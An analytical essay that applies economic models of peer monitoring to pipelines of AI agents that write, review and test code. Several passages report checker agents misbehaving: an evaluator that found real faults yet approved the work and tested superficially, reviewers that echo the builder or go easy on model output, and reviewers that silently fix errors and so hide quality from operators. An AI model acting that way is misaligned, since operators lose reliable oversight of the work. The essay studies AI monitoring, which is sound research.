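# Peer monitoring in sequential teams as a model for chained AI agents that check each other

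## Hidden effort in teams and chains of AI agents

In peer monitoring, one member of a team observes another. Economists began to model it around 1990. An employer often cannot see how hard someone is working, but a coworker nearby can. In some models, team members work in sequence, and each sees something of what the previous one did before deciding how hard to work.

Software companies now arrange AI agents in much the same order, with one agent writing code, another reviewing it, and a third testing the result. An AI agent here means a language model with a task, some context and usually tools, acting as one stage of a pipeline. The economic models make fairly precise predictions about teams arranged this way, but those predictions apply to a pipeline only if its agents resemble the models' workers in a few specific ways.

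### The free-rider problem

In team production, several people contribute to a single output, and nobody can tell from the output alone who contributed what. In economic models of teams, effort is an input that raises the output or the chance of success but is burdensome to the worker. The principal, who sets the task and the rewards, cannot see how much effort a worker chooses and so cannot reward it directly. Economists call this incentive problem moral hazard. Shirking means choosing low effort when the principal wants high effort.

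Suppose four workers produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts and split it equally. An effort of e costs a worker e²/2, in the same units as the output, so the marginal cost of effort is e. A worker who adds a little effort raises output by the same amount but receives only a quarter of the increase, so each worker stops at e = 1/4. The team as a whole receives the full increase, so it would do best if each worker raised effort until the marginal cost reached 1, at e = 1.

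When everyone's effort is 1/4, the team makes 1 in total and each worker nets about 0.22 after the cost of effort. When everyone's effort is 1, the team makes 4 and each worker nets 0.5, which all four would prefer. But a worker who drops back to 1/4 while the other three stay at 1 collects a quarter of 3.25, at a cost of about 0.03, and nets 0.78. All four have this same incentive, known as the free-rider problem, so they end up at 1/4.

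No rule for dividing output, equal or not, can make everyone work efficiently if pay depends on total output alone and the rule pays out exactly what the team produces. Holmstrom (1982) proved this in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, and Border (2004) fills in the steps of the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes. The example of the four workers shows why. Suppose all of them work at 1 and one cuts back by 0.1. Output falls from 4 to 3.9, and that worker saves 0.095 in effort. To make the cut unattractive, the rule has to take at least 0.095 from that worker. Total output does not show which worker cut back, so the rule has to take at least 0.095 from each of the four, or at least 0.38 in all. But a rule that always pays out the whole output can reduce total pay by only 0.1, the amount by which output fell. Border's proof also covers rules under which pay jumps suddenly at some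 level of output, so a sharp bonus threshold does not solve the problem.

Holmstrom's remedy is to let an outsider withhold some of the output. Suppose the outsider pays each of the four workers 0.9 if output reaches 4, and nothing if it falls short. Full effort then nets each worker 0.4, while a worker who falls short when the others do not nets zero at best. The outsider keeps 0.4 if output reaches 4 and the entire output if it doesn't. Full effort by everyone is now an equilibrium, meaning that no worker gains by changing course alone. Giving up is also an equilibrium, because if the other three have given up, the fourth would need an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to trigger the bonus. Holmstrom saw withholding output as a new role for the principal, and as a reason to expect firms that partly separate ownership from labour to have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among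 the workers.

### What a colleague can see

The proof depends on nobody knowing who shirked, so the argument changes if one worker can see another. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, showed that in a partnership of three or more it is enough for one partner to observe one other and report on what they do. When output falls short, the report indicates which side of the partnership the shortfall came from, so the rule can move money from that side to the other while the total paid out still equals the output. Miller's examples of possible observers are neighbours on a cooperative farm and on an assembly line.

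On an assembly line, workers also act in a set order. Strausz (1999), in *Efficiency in sequential partnerships*, proved that when workers act one after another and learn something about what earlier workers did, a rule that divides exactly the output among them can make them all work efficiently. Winter (2006), in *Co-location and Incentives*, defined a strict chain, in which each worker observes the immediate predecessor's effort, and showed that no other arrangement of who sees whom makes it cheaper for a principal to get everyone to work.

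The two papers that people most readily associate with peer monitoring don't model a chain in which each worker sees the previous worker's effort, so they can't support claims about what happens in one. Varian's *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (1989) takes as its main case the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, where small groups of borrowers answer for one another's loans. Its treatment of sequence starts from borrowers who differ in productivity. Kandel and Lazear (1992) added a "peer pressure" term to each worker's payoff. Both papers do address why one worker would watch another.

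### A pipeline that writes, reviews and tests

*How Missions Work* (Luan, 2026) describes Missions, a pipeline run by Factory, a company that makes AI coding agents. An orchestrating agent questions the user and writes a list of testable statements about how the finished software should behave before dividing the work into features. For each feature, a new writer agent starts with a fresh context, writes tests, and then writes the code. Once a group of features is complete, a reviewer agent reads the code and the writer's trajectory, the record of the writer's steps. A separate tester agent runs the application and uses it as a customer would, without looking at the code. (Luan calls the writers "workers" and the other two "validators".) In a talk on the same system, *The Multi-Agent Architecture That Actually Ships*, Alvoeiro adds that the review stage also runs the test suite and other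 automatic checks, and that the checkers have not seen the implementation before.

The reviewer and the tester report faults to the orchestrator but don't repair them. The orchestrator turns the faults into new features for new writers, and the cycle repeats until the group of features passes.

Luan gives figures for one run, which built a copy of the workplace chat program Slack in 16.5 hours. Checking took 37.2% of that time. The checkers raised 81 issues, 65 of them serious enough to block progress, and the orchestrator added 21 repair jobs to the 40 features it had originally planned. None of the six milestones passed its first round of checking, and the last ones needed four rounds. The checkers found many faults, but this is a single run that the company chose to publish, and the figures don't show how many faults the checkers missed.

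*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where the company's Codex agent wrote all of the roughly one million lines of code in a product. Agents also do almost all of the reviewing. Human engineers may review a change but do not have to.

Missions differs from Winter's chain in that the reviewer and the tester both examine the writer's product, and the tester does not look at the reviewer's work. Nobody monitors the reviewer directly, although testing will sometimes reveal a fault that the reviewer should have caught. The agents do not share the output, because the user who ordered the software keeps all of it, so Holmstrom's budget-balancing problem does not arise. The remaining economic problem is that the user, who is the principal here, sees the finished application but not how much care went into each stage.

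### Deterrence and correction

A check can improve work through deterrence, where a worker who expects the check takes more care from the start, or through correction, where the checker finds an error and gets it repaired.

As an invented example of how deterrence and correction combine, suppose a writer leaves an error in 20% of features when it expects no check and in 10% when it expects one. Suppose also that the checker's miss rate, the share of errors it lets through, is 30%, and that every error it finds is repaired properly. Deterrence alone would reduce the share of faulty features from 20% to 10%, correction alone would reduce it to 6%, and both together would reduce it to 3%.

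The economics of hidden effort is almost entirely about deterrence. Holmstrom's outsider deters shirking by threatening to withhold pay, never has to carry out the threat if it succeeds, and does not repair any work. In Winter's model, the second worker sees whether the first one worked but not how the first task turned out, and cannot fix it. The first worker works because the second would respond to shirking by shirking too, which would harm the whole project and reduce everyone's reward. That threat is believable among people, but a reviewer agent that gave up on its own job when it found sloppy code would be malfunctioning.

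The log of a pipeline like Missions, by contrast, records correction: issues raised, repairs ordered, and rounds repeated. It can't show deterrence, because errors that the writers never made leave no entry. Detecting deterrence would require running the same writers on the same tasks with and without the expectation of review, and counting the errors before any checker had touched the work. Luan reports no such comparison, so the 81 issues are good evidence that the checkers find problems, but they don't show whether the writers took more care.

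### The analogy as an argument

The argument for applying the theory to AI agents is roughly that people work harder for a given reward when the next worker in line can see their effort, and that a pipeline in which agents check one another is a team of this kind. If so, the checks should make the agents do better work, in addition to catching errors. The argument depends on the pipeline really being such a team, which requires four premises to hold.

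1. The checker has reason to check carefully. In the economic models the reason is pay: Miller's observing partner, for instance, reports truthfully because the sharing rule makes the truthful report the best-paid one. A reviewer agent draws no pay, so its care has to come from training and instructions, and these can fall short. In an engineering post of March 2026, Anthropic described a pipeline with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. In early runs the evaluator, built on the company's Claude model, found real faults and then approved the work anyway. It also tended to test superficially. Several rounds of rewriting its instructions made it much better, though it still missed bugs in the deeper parts of the application. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since overtaken, so the episode shows that careful checking does not come automatically and says little about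 how careful today's checkers are.

2. What the checker sees reveals something like effort. Winter's second worker sees effort itself. A reviewer agent sees code, and good code may come from an easy task just as bad code may come from a hard one. The trajectory that Factory's reviewers read is closer to a view of effort, since it records what the writer tried and tested. Whether a language model has anything that deserves the name, an input that is costly to it and that it could choose to hold back, is a harder matter.

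3. The checked agent anticipates the check and works differently because of it. The first worker in a chain holds a stake in the final outcome and can foresee how the next worker will react. In Missions the writer hands over its feature and stops, and if the reviewer finds a fault, a different writer gets the repair job. Nothing happens to the agent that made the mistake. If the expectation of review improves its work at all, the effect must come through its instructions or through habits from training.

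4. Checkers' misses are largely independent. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and miss them independently, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same ones, the second checker adds nothing and 20% still get through. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, who run planning, building, review and release agents for a commercial design product, list "correlated review" among the failures that recurred in their work: a reviewer with the same premise and context as the builder may just restate the builder's conclusion. They do not report how often it happened. Anthropic's engineer observed a related bias, a tendency of language models to be generous towards the output of language models. Factory's design allows a different model for each role, which may help, but a different model is not necessarily one with different blind spots.

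Deterrence needs the first three of these premises together, because a writer gains by taking more care only if it expects a check that is careful and informative enough to tell care from carelessness. Correction can do without the second and third, because a bug is just as fixable when its author never expected a check. It does need a careful checker whose misses do not coincide with the writer's mistakes or the previous checker's misses. A pipeline might therefore have almost nothing in common with Winter's chain and still be worth running as a series of filters. The value of each extra filter would then depend on how independent the filters are, which the theory of hidden effort does little to explain.

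## Varian on agents who monitor other agents

Hal Varian's 1989 working paper appeared in the *Journal of Institutional and Theoretical Economics* in 1990. The agents in its title are people, since in economics an agent is anyone who acts for a principal. Earlier theory mostly assumed that a principal cannot observe a worker's effort or skill. Varian objected that the principal often could, though with difficulty, and that other workers might do so easily. He uses several small models to work out how a principal could profit from that difference.

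### The Grameen Bank

A village moneylender in Bangladesh in the 1980s might charge 150% interest a year, when world rates were around 10 to 20%. The moneylender already knew everyone, but outside lenders would have had to vet borrowers and follow up with them. The loans were so small that the cost of doing this could easily exceed the profit, so outside lenders did not undercut the moneylender.

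The Grameen Bank, founded by the economist Muhammad Yunus, addressed this problem by lending to people in groups of about five. Two members borrowed first. If they repaid, two more could borrow, and then the fifth. If one member defaulted, the whole group could lose access to credit, so members had reason to choose one another carefully and press late payers to repay. Varian cites a loan recovery rate of 98%, compared with 30 to 40% for conventional lenders in Bangladesh.

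Those figures do not show how much of the success came from the groups. Ghatak and Guinnane (1999), in *The economics of lending with joint liability*, point out that most lenders of this kind also monitor borrowers intensively themselves and promise further loans to those who repay. They found little evidence on which of these features mattered most. Varian drew questions from Grameen but did not try to model it closely. The lender in his paper maximises profit, whereas Grameen did not, and the paper does not model the pressure that members put on a defaulter.

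### A monitor who helps or a monitor who punishes

Suppose a principal can hire a monitor to influence a worker. The monitor could make the action the principal wants easier, or make the alternative more unpleasant.

In Varian's model, the worker dislikes risk and chooses between two actions. Each action puts some burden on the worker and has its own probabilities of high and low output. The principal sees only the output, so pay has to depend on it and meet two conditions. Under the participation condition, taking the action the principal wants must leave the worker at least as well off as turning down the job. Under the incentive condition, it must leave the worker at least as well off as taking the other action.

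The participation and incentive conditions have multipliers, λ and μ respectively, which measure how much the principal would gain if each condition were one unit easier to meet. Taking a dollar off the cost of the wanted action makes both conditions easier to meet, because the job becomes more attractive compared with both having no job and taking the unwanted action. That is worth λ + μ to the principal. Adding a dollar to the cost of the unwanted action eases only the incentive condition, so it is worth μ. The principal therefore prefers a monitor who helps with the wanted action to one who penalizes the unwanted action.

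The difference can be large. As an invented example, suppose the wanted action succeeds 80% of the time and costs the worker 4, the alternative succeeds 40% of the time and costs 3, and the worker values any amount of pay at its square root. The cheapest scheme that works pays 20.25 for success and 4 for failure, or 17 on average. A monitor who lowers the cost of the wanted action to 3.5 reduces average pay to 12.5. A monitor who raises the cost of the alternative to 3.5 reduces it only to 16.25. (At the starting point λ is 8 and μ is 2.)

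This comparison is between changes of equal size and leaves out what the monitor charges to make them. A threat that nobody has to carry out may cost very little, so punishment could still be better value.

In a pipeline, the nearest equivalent is the choice between a reviewer that helps repair the work and one that only rejects it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of organising checks, with seven coding models on two sets of programming tasks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In four of the designs, a separate critic model tested the finished work and returned its findings to the writer, which made the repairs. Average accuracy rose by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench, and total cost rose by at most 25%. In three other designs, the system blocked the writer from finishing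 and prompted it to keep working. Accuracy rose by 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and by 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench, while costs rose by roughly 50 to 75%.

This comparison of help with rejection is imperfect because the rejected writers had to check their own work, whereas the critic was a separate model and cheaper than most of the writers. A rejection alone was also sometimes enough. On one task, a model wrote a search pattern that missed dates placed before an IP address. In one run it fixed the fault after the critic demonstrated it, and in another it found the same fault by itself after a rejection.

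Whether a detected error gets repaired seems to depend on what the reviewer passes back. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), repair was easy when the check supplied the correct value from a database, but when a check only signalled that a value was unreliable, just 46% of the regenerated values were correct.

In Varian's model, the helper always makes the right action easier, but real reviewers are less dependable. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and gave the same solutions to different reviewers. The reviewers wrote a critique whenever they rejected a solution. A reviewer from another model family raised accuracy from 52% to 64%. When the model reviewed its own work, it rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers. It then kept 15 of those answers and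 changed the other three to wrong ones.

A reviewer that rewrites the answer itself can also fail. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied debate and self-correction in older models such as GPT-4.1. When a model changed an earlier answer, the new answer was wrong 53 to 94% of the time. The earlier answer had nearly always been wrong as well, so these changes did little harm or good.

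In Varian's theorem, the advantage of a monitor who helps over one who punishes is exactly λ, which is positive because a worker has to be persuaded to take the job. An AI agent cannot turn the job down, so λ is zero and the theorem would rank the two monitors equally. If helpful AI reviewers still do better, the theorem does not explain why.

A different formula in the same part of the paper carries over better to AI agents. It applies when the monitor changes the probabilities of success instead of the worker's costs. Part of the principal's gain is then the extra output minus any extra pay, and this part does not depend on what the worker wants. A critic that points out a bug produces this kind of gain, because it helps by correcting the work rather than by deterring the worker.

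### When workers insure one another

Grameen's members promised to help anyone in the group who got into difficulty. In Varian's analysis, whether such a promise helps the principal depends on whether the workers can see more than the principal can.

If the workers see only the output that the principal sees, mutual insurance hurts the principal. The principal pays more for high output than for low output to motivate the workers, and when the workers agree to share their pay, they narrow that gap. The principal could have offered the smoother pay itself but chose not to. Even a principal who foresees the agreement is worse off, because it can then use only pay schemes that leave the workers nothing to gain by sharing.

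The result reverses if the workers can also see misfortunes that the principal cannot, such as an illness that uses up part of someone's earnings. Suppose that, at a given level of output, luck leaves a worker with either 64 or 144, with equal probability. The average is 104, but a worker who values money at its square root would be just as happy with a guaranteed 100. If a large group pools its earnings so that each member gets 104 for sure, the principal can cut everyone's pay by 4 without leaving them worse off than they were before pooling. The incentive to produce more is unchanged, and the principal keeps the gain.

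Workers' private agreements can benefit the principal, rather than harm it, when the same people work together repeatedly. Glover, citing 1997 work by Arya and colleagues, notes that the principal can then use measures of the group's total performance to turn these agreements to its advantage, by encouraging workers to monitor one another.

AI agents have no income to share, so only a loose version of this applies to them. If a reviewer silently fixes a writer's mistakes, the product improves, but an operator who compares writer models by pass rate can no longer tell which ones are good. If the reviewer instead reports that a broken test server caused a failure, the operator learns something that the pass rate does not show.

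### Who gets into the group

Grameen let borrowers form their own groups, presumably because neighbours know who is a good risk. In Varian's model, good borrowers turn a loan of 1 into V, and bad borrowers turn it into nothing. The bank can pay for an interview to find out which kind a borrower is. If V is 1.5 and an interview costs 1, interviewing every borrower is not worthwhile, since each good loan creates a surplus of only 0.5. But if the bank interviews one randomly chosen member of a group and lends to all of them or to none, a group of five good borrowers creates a surplus of 2.5, which covers the interview.

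The scheme fails if bad borrowers can buy their way in. Suppose a group has n good members and a bad borrower wants to join. The bad borrower can offer the whole loan as a bribe, or 1/n to each member. If the bank makes all the loans at once, a member who refuses the bribe gets V − 1. A member who accepts gets V − 1 + 1/n if the bank interviews one of the good members, and nothing if it interviews the bad one. The members refuse if

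n/(n + 1) × (V − 1 + 1/n) < V − 1,

which simplifies to V > 2. The size of the group drops out, so however large it is, the members keep bad risks out only if their own projects more than double the money.

Lending in turn makes them more careful. There is now an even chance that the bad borrower comes before any given good member in the queue. If so, the default ends that member's chance of a loan, and the member has only the bribe. The condition becomes

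n/(n + 1) × [½ × 1/n + ½ × (V − 1 + 1/n)] < V − 1,

or V > 1 + 2/(n + 2). With four good members, the threshold falls from 2 to 4/3. If V is 1.5, for example, refusing the bribe is worth 0.5 to each of the four. Accepting it is worth 0.6 when the loans are simultaneous but only 0.4 when they are sequential.

The threshold approaches 1 as the group grows. That conclusion is too favourable to large groups, because Varian assumes that members of a group of any size know one another's quality without effort or expense, and that they do not mind waiting for their loans.

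In a different model, Ghatak and Guinnane found that bribes would not lead safe and risky borrowers to form groups together. Both kinds of borrower can get loans in that model, and a borrower whose project succeeds pays a penalty if a partner's fails. Suppose safe projects succeed 90% of the time and risky ones 50%, and the penalty is 1. Replacing a risky partner with a safe one saves a risky borrower 0.2 on average. Replacing a safe partner with a risky one costs a safe borrower 0.36, because the safe borrower succeeds, and so has to pay, more often. The risky borrower would therefore not offer a large enough bribe to make up for the safe borrower's loss. Varian's bad borrower can pay more because joining the group is the only way to get a loan.

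The operator of a pipeline usually picks the models, but an orchestrating agent could pick them instead. Varian's scheme would require that agent to know which models are good and to lose something by admitting a bad one. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), AI agents chose which of two peers to delegate to in each of 50 rounds. They usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one.

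Investigating candidates works better, though not for every purpose. In *You're Hired*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested methods for choosing teams of four from larger pools of models. They added models that had been trained to misbehave but had innocent-looking descriptions. Choosing a varied team from the descriptions kept these models out about as well as choosing at random. Having a recruiter model interview each candidate kept them out best, and this resembles the bank's interview more than what a neighbour already knows.

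However, the interviews did not reliably produce capable teams. In one set-up with a pool of 32 models, the interviewed teams solved 33.9% of school mathematics problems, while random teams averaged 49.6%.

### Teaching before taking a turn

In Varian's last model, the principal's problem is hidden skill rather than hidden effort. One worker may know how to do the job better and can advise the other.

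In a single period, a skilled worker can produce a given output at lower cost than an unskilled one, but the principal can't tell them apart. The principal offers a large job and a small job, each with its own wage. A skilled worker could take the small job and keep the difference between the wage and their own lower cost, so the large job has to pay them at least that much above their cost of doing it. To reduce this extra pay, the principal makes the small job smaller than would otherwise be efficient.

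For example, suppose half the workers are skilled, each unit of output is worth 1, and producing x units costs a skilled worker x²/2 and an unskilled one x². The efficient size for the small job is 1/2, but the principal earns the most by setting it at 1/3. That reduces the extra pay for a skilled worker from 1/8 to 1/18.

Now the principal puts workers into pairs at random. One works in the first period, and the other can offer advice before working in the second. Varian assumes that teaching is free and makes an unskilled worker fully skilled. If skilled workers always teach, the chance of high output in the first period rises from 1/2 to 3/4, because a pair then needs only one skilled worker to achieve it.

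If output is low in the first period, the principal therefore learns that the second worker is unskilled too. The principal no longer has to worry about a skilled worker taking the small job, and would like to raise it to its efficient size of 1/2. But if skilled workers expected that, they would not teach in the first period, pretend to be unskilled in the second, and collect 1/8 instead of 1/18. To get them to teach, the principal has to commit to keeping the small job at 1/3 even after learning that the worker is unskilled.

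This problem doesn't arise with AI agents that have no future pay to protect, so an operator can use whatever an early stage reveals. Varian's assumption that useful knowledge passes easily from one worker to another fits AI agents less well. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs had evidence against the error in the record before the failure occurred, so no agent needed an incentive to reveal it. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence.

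Gathering the evidence may also be costly. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which an agent bears a cost to obtain information that mainly benefits the next agent. The game measures separately whether agents obtain the information, pass it on and use it.

### Wernerfelt's objection

In a comment published with Varian's paper, Birger Wernerfelt (1990) thought the results applied well beyond banking. Supervisors often choose the people whose work they will be responsible for, and firms sometimes reward trainers partly for how well their trainees do. Wernerfelt called the timing in the teaching model "inessential", because the result comes from making one worker's pay depend on another's output. Timing does matter in group formation, where lending in turn lowers the threshold from 2 to 4/3.

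Wernerfelt objected mainly to the comparison between one worker and many. A principal with several workers can always ignore the connections between them and treat each one separately, so in these models having more workers can never make the principal worse off. The corresponding mistake with pipelines would be to credit a second agent with gains that the same money could have bought from the first. Zhang and colleagues' cost figures help with this comparison, since their critics generally achieved more for the money than having the writer recheck its own work. Extra critics brought smaller gains. On Terminal-Bench, using four critics instead of one raised accuracy by 3.1 points and total cost by a third.

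Wernerfelt proposed comparing the group with a market. Credit bureaus can identify good borrowers and schools can teach skills, and both work better on a large scale, so large markets might do these jobs better than small groups. Wernerfelt's only evidence for this conjecture was that Western banks did not lend in Grameen's way. The equivalent for AI would be published tests of models, which many operators could use without asking their agents to judge one another.

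Grameen later relied less on groups. Armendariz and Morduch report in *Microfinance Beyond Group Lending* that it stopped using group lending for its wealthier and most established borrowers, whom the group programmes had tended to hold back. According to *Grameen II At the end of 2003* (2004), the bank's new system also ended the group's joint liability for one member's loan.

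## Kandel and Lazear on peer pressure

Varian's paper left out the pressure that members of a borrowing group put on a defaulter. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, built a model of teamwork around that kind of pressure. They wanted to explain how profit sharing could motivate people in an organisation of any size, despite the free-rider problem.

In the model, N workers share their output equally. Each one chooses effort to make the following as large as possible:

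f(e)/N − C(e) − P

The team's output, f(e), depends on everyone's effort. C(e) is the cost of the worker's own effort, and P is the pressure the worker feels from colleagues, measured in the same units as pay. P could represent a reprimand, being ignored or guilt. A worker who tries a little harder gets 1/N of the extra output and also escapes some of the pressure, so workers put in more effort than they would without P.

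### Pressure in the four-worker team

Take the four workers from the earlier example, who split their output equally and pay e²/2 for an effort of e. Suppose the pressure on each worker is

γ × (average effort of the others − own effort),

where γ measures how strongly colleagues react to someone who falls behind. An extra unit of effort now brings a worker 1/4 in output and γ in reduced pressure, so each worker stops at e = 1/4 + γ. If γ is 3/4, everyone works at the efficient level of 1, even though the team still pays out exactly what it produces. This does not contradict Holmstrom's proof, which assumes that workers care only about their pay and the cost of their effort.

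When everyone works equally hard, nobody is behind and the pressure is zero. Each worker nets 0.5, compared with 0.22 in the team without pressure.

But γ can also be too high. At 1.5, everyone works at 1.75 and nets 0.22 again, the same as with no pressure. Above that, the workers are worse off than when they were free riding. They would all prefer to slow down together, but no one wants to slow down alone because they would fall behind the others.

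Workers can also lose out because the pressure never goes away. Suppose colleagues compare each worker with a fixed standard of 2, so the pressure is 3/4 × (2 − e). Everyone still works at 1, but each worker now feels pressure of 0.75 and nets −0.25. Differences between workers can have a similar effect. *When Should the Talented Receive Weaker Incentives?*, a later paper by Hehenkamp and Kaarboe, models a team whose members differ in productivity but feel pressure to work about as hard as one another. The less productive members do less, and everyone feels some pressure.

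The formula with γ also rewards workers for getting ahead of the others, which may be unrealistic. If pressure falls only on those who lag behind, and γ is 3/4, the team can settle at any common effort between 1/4 and 1, so peer pressure can hold it at a low standard as well as a high one. Suppose all four work at 1/2. A worker who does less comes under pressure, while one who does more gets only a quarter of the extra output, which is too little to justify the extra effort.

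### When watching raises effort

Kandel and Lazear also let workers decide how closely to watch one another. Watching raises effort only if it increases the pressure a worker can avoid by trying harder. This means the cross-derivative of peer pressure, P, with respect to effort and watching must be negative.

Suppose colleagues watch with intensity m and complain in proportion to how far a worker's effort e falls short of 1, so that P = m(1 − e). Each worker then chooses an effort of 1/4 + m, so closer watching makes them work harder. If colleagues instead complain the same amount however hard the worker tries, then P = m, and more complaining makes the worker more miserable but leaves effort at 1/4.

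The same condition would apply to an AI reviewer meant to deter bad work. If it rejected good and bad work equally often, a harsher penalty for rejection would give the writer no reason to do better.

Watching also takes time, and the watcher gives up all of that time but shares the benefit with the team. Suppose watching one colleague takes time worth 0.01 units of output and raises that colleague's effort, and so the team's output, by 0.1. In a team of four, the watcher's share of the extra output is 0.025, so watching is worthwhile. In a team of 40, the share is only 0.0025, less than the value of the time spent, which is why monitoring fades in large groups.

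The result depends on how many people one worker can watch. If the same glance made all 39 colleagues work harder by 0.1, the watcher's share would be almost 0.1. A large team in one open room might therefore monitor itself better than a smaller one spread over several sites.

### Guilt and shame

Kandel and Lazear distinguish two kinds of pressure, guilt and shame. A worker who has let colleagues down can feel guilt even if nobody can find out who did it, but shame requires an observer. An employer who relies on shame therefore has to let workers see one another. Guilt doesn't require this, but the worker must already care about the people who lose out.

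Researchers can use supermarket checkouts to distinguish guilt from shame. When one cashier is slow, more customers go to the others, and the slow cashier's pay hardly changes. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2006) used two years of scanner records from a supermarket chain to measure how cashiers' speed changed as colleagues started and finished shifts. Replacing a slower-than-average colleague with a faster-than-average one made the other cashiers about 1.1% faster.

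Because of the checkout layout, some cashiers could see a colleague who could not see them. When a fast colleague arrived, cashiers sped up only if that colleague could see them. Seeing the fast colleague made no difference by itself, and cashiers slowed down when any colleague arrived who could not see them. They responded more to colleagues whose shifts often overlapped with theirs. These results fit shame much better than guilt, though the effects were small and a cashier's speed is unusually easy to observe.

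### Punishing those who fail to punish

Shame works only if someone is willing to impose it. Confronting a colleague is unpleasant, and the whole team shares the benefit, so each worker would rather leave it to someone else. The team could punish members who let shirkers off, but punishing them would be unpleasant too, and someone would have to make sure it happened.

Kandel and Lazear's answer is to arrange the punishers in a circle. In a team of four, A watches B, B watches C, C watches D, and D watches A. If C shirks and B doesn't punish C, A punishes B, and if A fails to do that, D punishes A. Because the circle has no last member, anyone who neglects to punish is punished by the person watching them.

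The circle may still fail to start, because nobody has a reason to punish anyone if each worker expects the one behind to do nothing. Each worker also has to see whether the next one worked and whether they punished. A chain has a further weakness, because its last member has nobody behind them. In a pipeline, someone outside the chain would have to check the final checker.

People may not need the circle. In *Mutual Monitoring in Teams*, Carpenter, Bowles and Gintis (2006) objected that Kandel and Lazear's workers monitor and punish only for material gain. In their experiment, players could pay to punish teammates who contributed too little to a common fund. Players punished even in the final round, when they could not benefit from any improvement, and even when punishing cost more than the group stood to gain. Shirkers generally contributed more in the round after being punished.

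If people value punishing shirkers for its own sake, their motive to punish need not weaken as the team grows. Carpenter (2007), in *Punishing free-riders*, compared groups of five and ten and found that the larger groups contributed no less. Contributions fell when obstacles prevented members from monitoring one another, so monitoring seems to have mattered more than group size within this range.

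Size does seem to matter in real firms. Freeman, Kruse and Blasi (2010), in *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism*, surveyed workers about what they would do if a colleague was slacking. Workers in small firms were more likely to say they would act, especially if the firm had some form of shared pay.

In some of the companies they surveyed, Freeman and his coauthors also asked workers about their past behaviour. Of those who had seen a colleague underperform for an extended period, 34% had spoken to the colleague, 46% had spoken to a supervisor or manager, and 29% had done nothing. Workers may have described their own behaviour too favourably, but their answers suggest that they apply much of their peer pressure through supervisors and managers.

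### Reporting a colleague to the boss

Carpenter, Robbett and Akbar (2016), in *Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting*, tested this route in an experiment with 264 students. Each group had one manager and three workers, who stayed together for ten rounds. Each worker chose an effort level from 1 to 8. Each unit of effort cost the worker 5 experimental dollars and added 25 to the firm's profits.

The workers could see one another's effort, but the manager saw only an unreliable warning flag. A worker had a 50% chance of getting a flag at the lowest effort and a 29% chance at the highest. The manager could pay 5 to fine a worker 20. In some groups each worker received 12% of the profits on top of a fixed wage, and in some groups workers could pay 5 to report a colleague for low effort.

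The flags alone could not deter shirking under Kandel and Lazear's condition, because an extra unit of effort would reduce the expected fine by only 0.6 even if a manager fined every flagged worker. Reports from colleagues were far more informative. In the groups that allowed them, managers fined 23% of workers with no reports, 61% of those with one and 91% of those with two.

Average effort was as follows:

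| | Without reporting | With reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage only | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Fixed wage and profit share | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Under fixed wages, the benefit of reporting had largely disappeared by the second half of the experiment, but it lasted when workers shared the profits. A report could not recover the money that a shirker had already cost the others, so selfish workers had little reason to pay for one. The researchers argue that profit sharing gave workers a grievance, because a shirker was now taking money from them, and that they were willing to pay to retaliate.

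The accuracy of fines mattered as well as their severity. Shirkers tended to work harder after a fine, but hard workers fined by mistake could become much less willing to make an effort.

Monitoring of this kind also costs the employer money. In the model in *Peer Pressure in an Agency Relationship* (Barron and Gjerde, 1997), the employer has to compensate workers for the effort of monitoring and for the pressure they suffer. Suppose a larger bonus would raise output by 1 per worker, but each worker would need 0.7 to make up for the extra effort and 0.4 to make up for watching and being watched. The employer would have to raise pay by 1.1 to keep the workers from leaving, so the larger bonus would lose money. Barron and Gjerde identify conditions under which an employer should weaken the link between pay and output to discourage excessive monitoring.

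A pipeline operator pays for the computing time that checking uses but does not have to compensate AI agents for the unpleasantness of peer pressure. The operator can also set the amount of checking directly, which is simpler than adjusting a bonus and waiting to see how much workers watch one another.

### The Continental Airlines bonus

Kandel and Lazear considered the argument that Japanese firms have team spirit because they link pay to company-wide profits. Free riding should be severe in a firm with thousands of employees, so any benefit would have to come from something other than the direct financial incentive.

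In 1994, Continental Airlines had the worst on-time record of the ten airlines in the US government's ranking. Starting in February 1995, it promised each of its 35,000 hourly employees a $65 bonus for every month it ranked in the top five. A worker whose extra care raised the chance of a bonus by one in a thousand would have gained an average of 6.5 cents a month. Even so, the employees earned the bonus in ten of the first twelve months.

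The bonus may not explain all of the improvement. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011) point out in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* that Continental also allowed more time between flights and replaced or moved the senior manager at every airport. Knez and Simester (2001) nevertheless concluded in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* that the bonus had improved performance. They compared airports where workers were eligible for the bonus with airports where they were not, as the 2000 version of their paper describes. This helps to separate the effect of the bonus from the effects of changes that affected both kinds of airport.

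Knez and Simester argued that the bonus worked because Continental's employees belonged to autonomous work groups, whose members could monitor one another. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence that the bonus worked. Carpenter, Robbett and Akbar note that the evidence for monitoring consists of anecdotes from interviews with managers.

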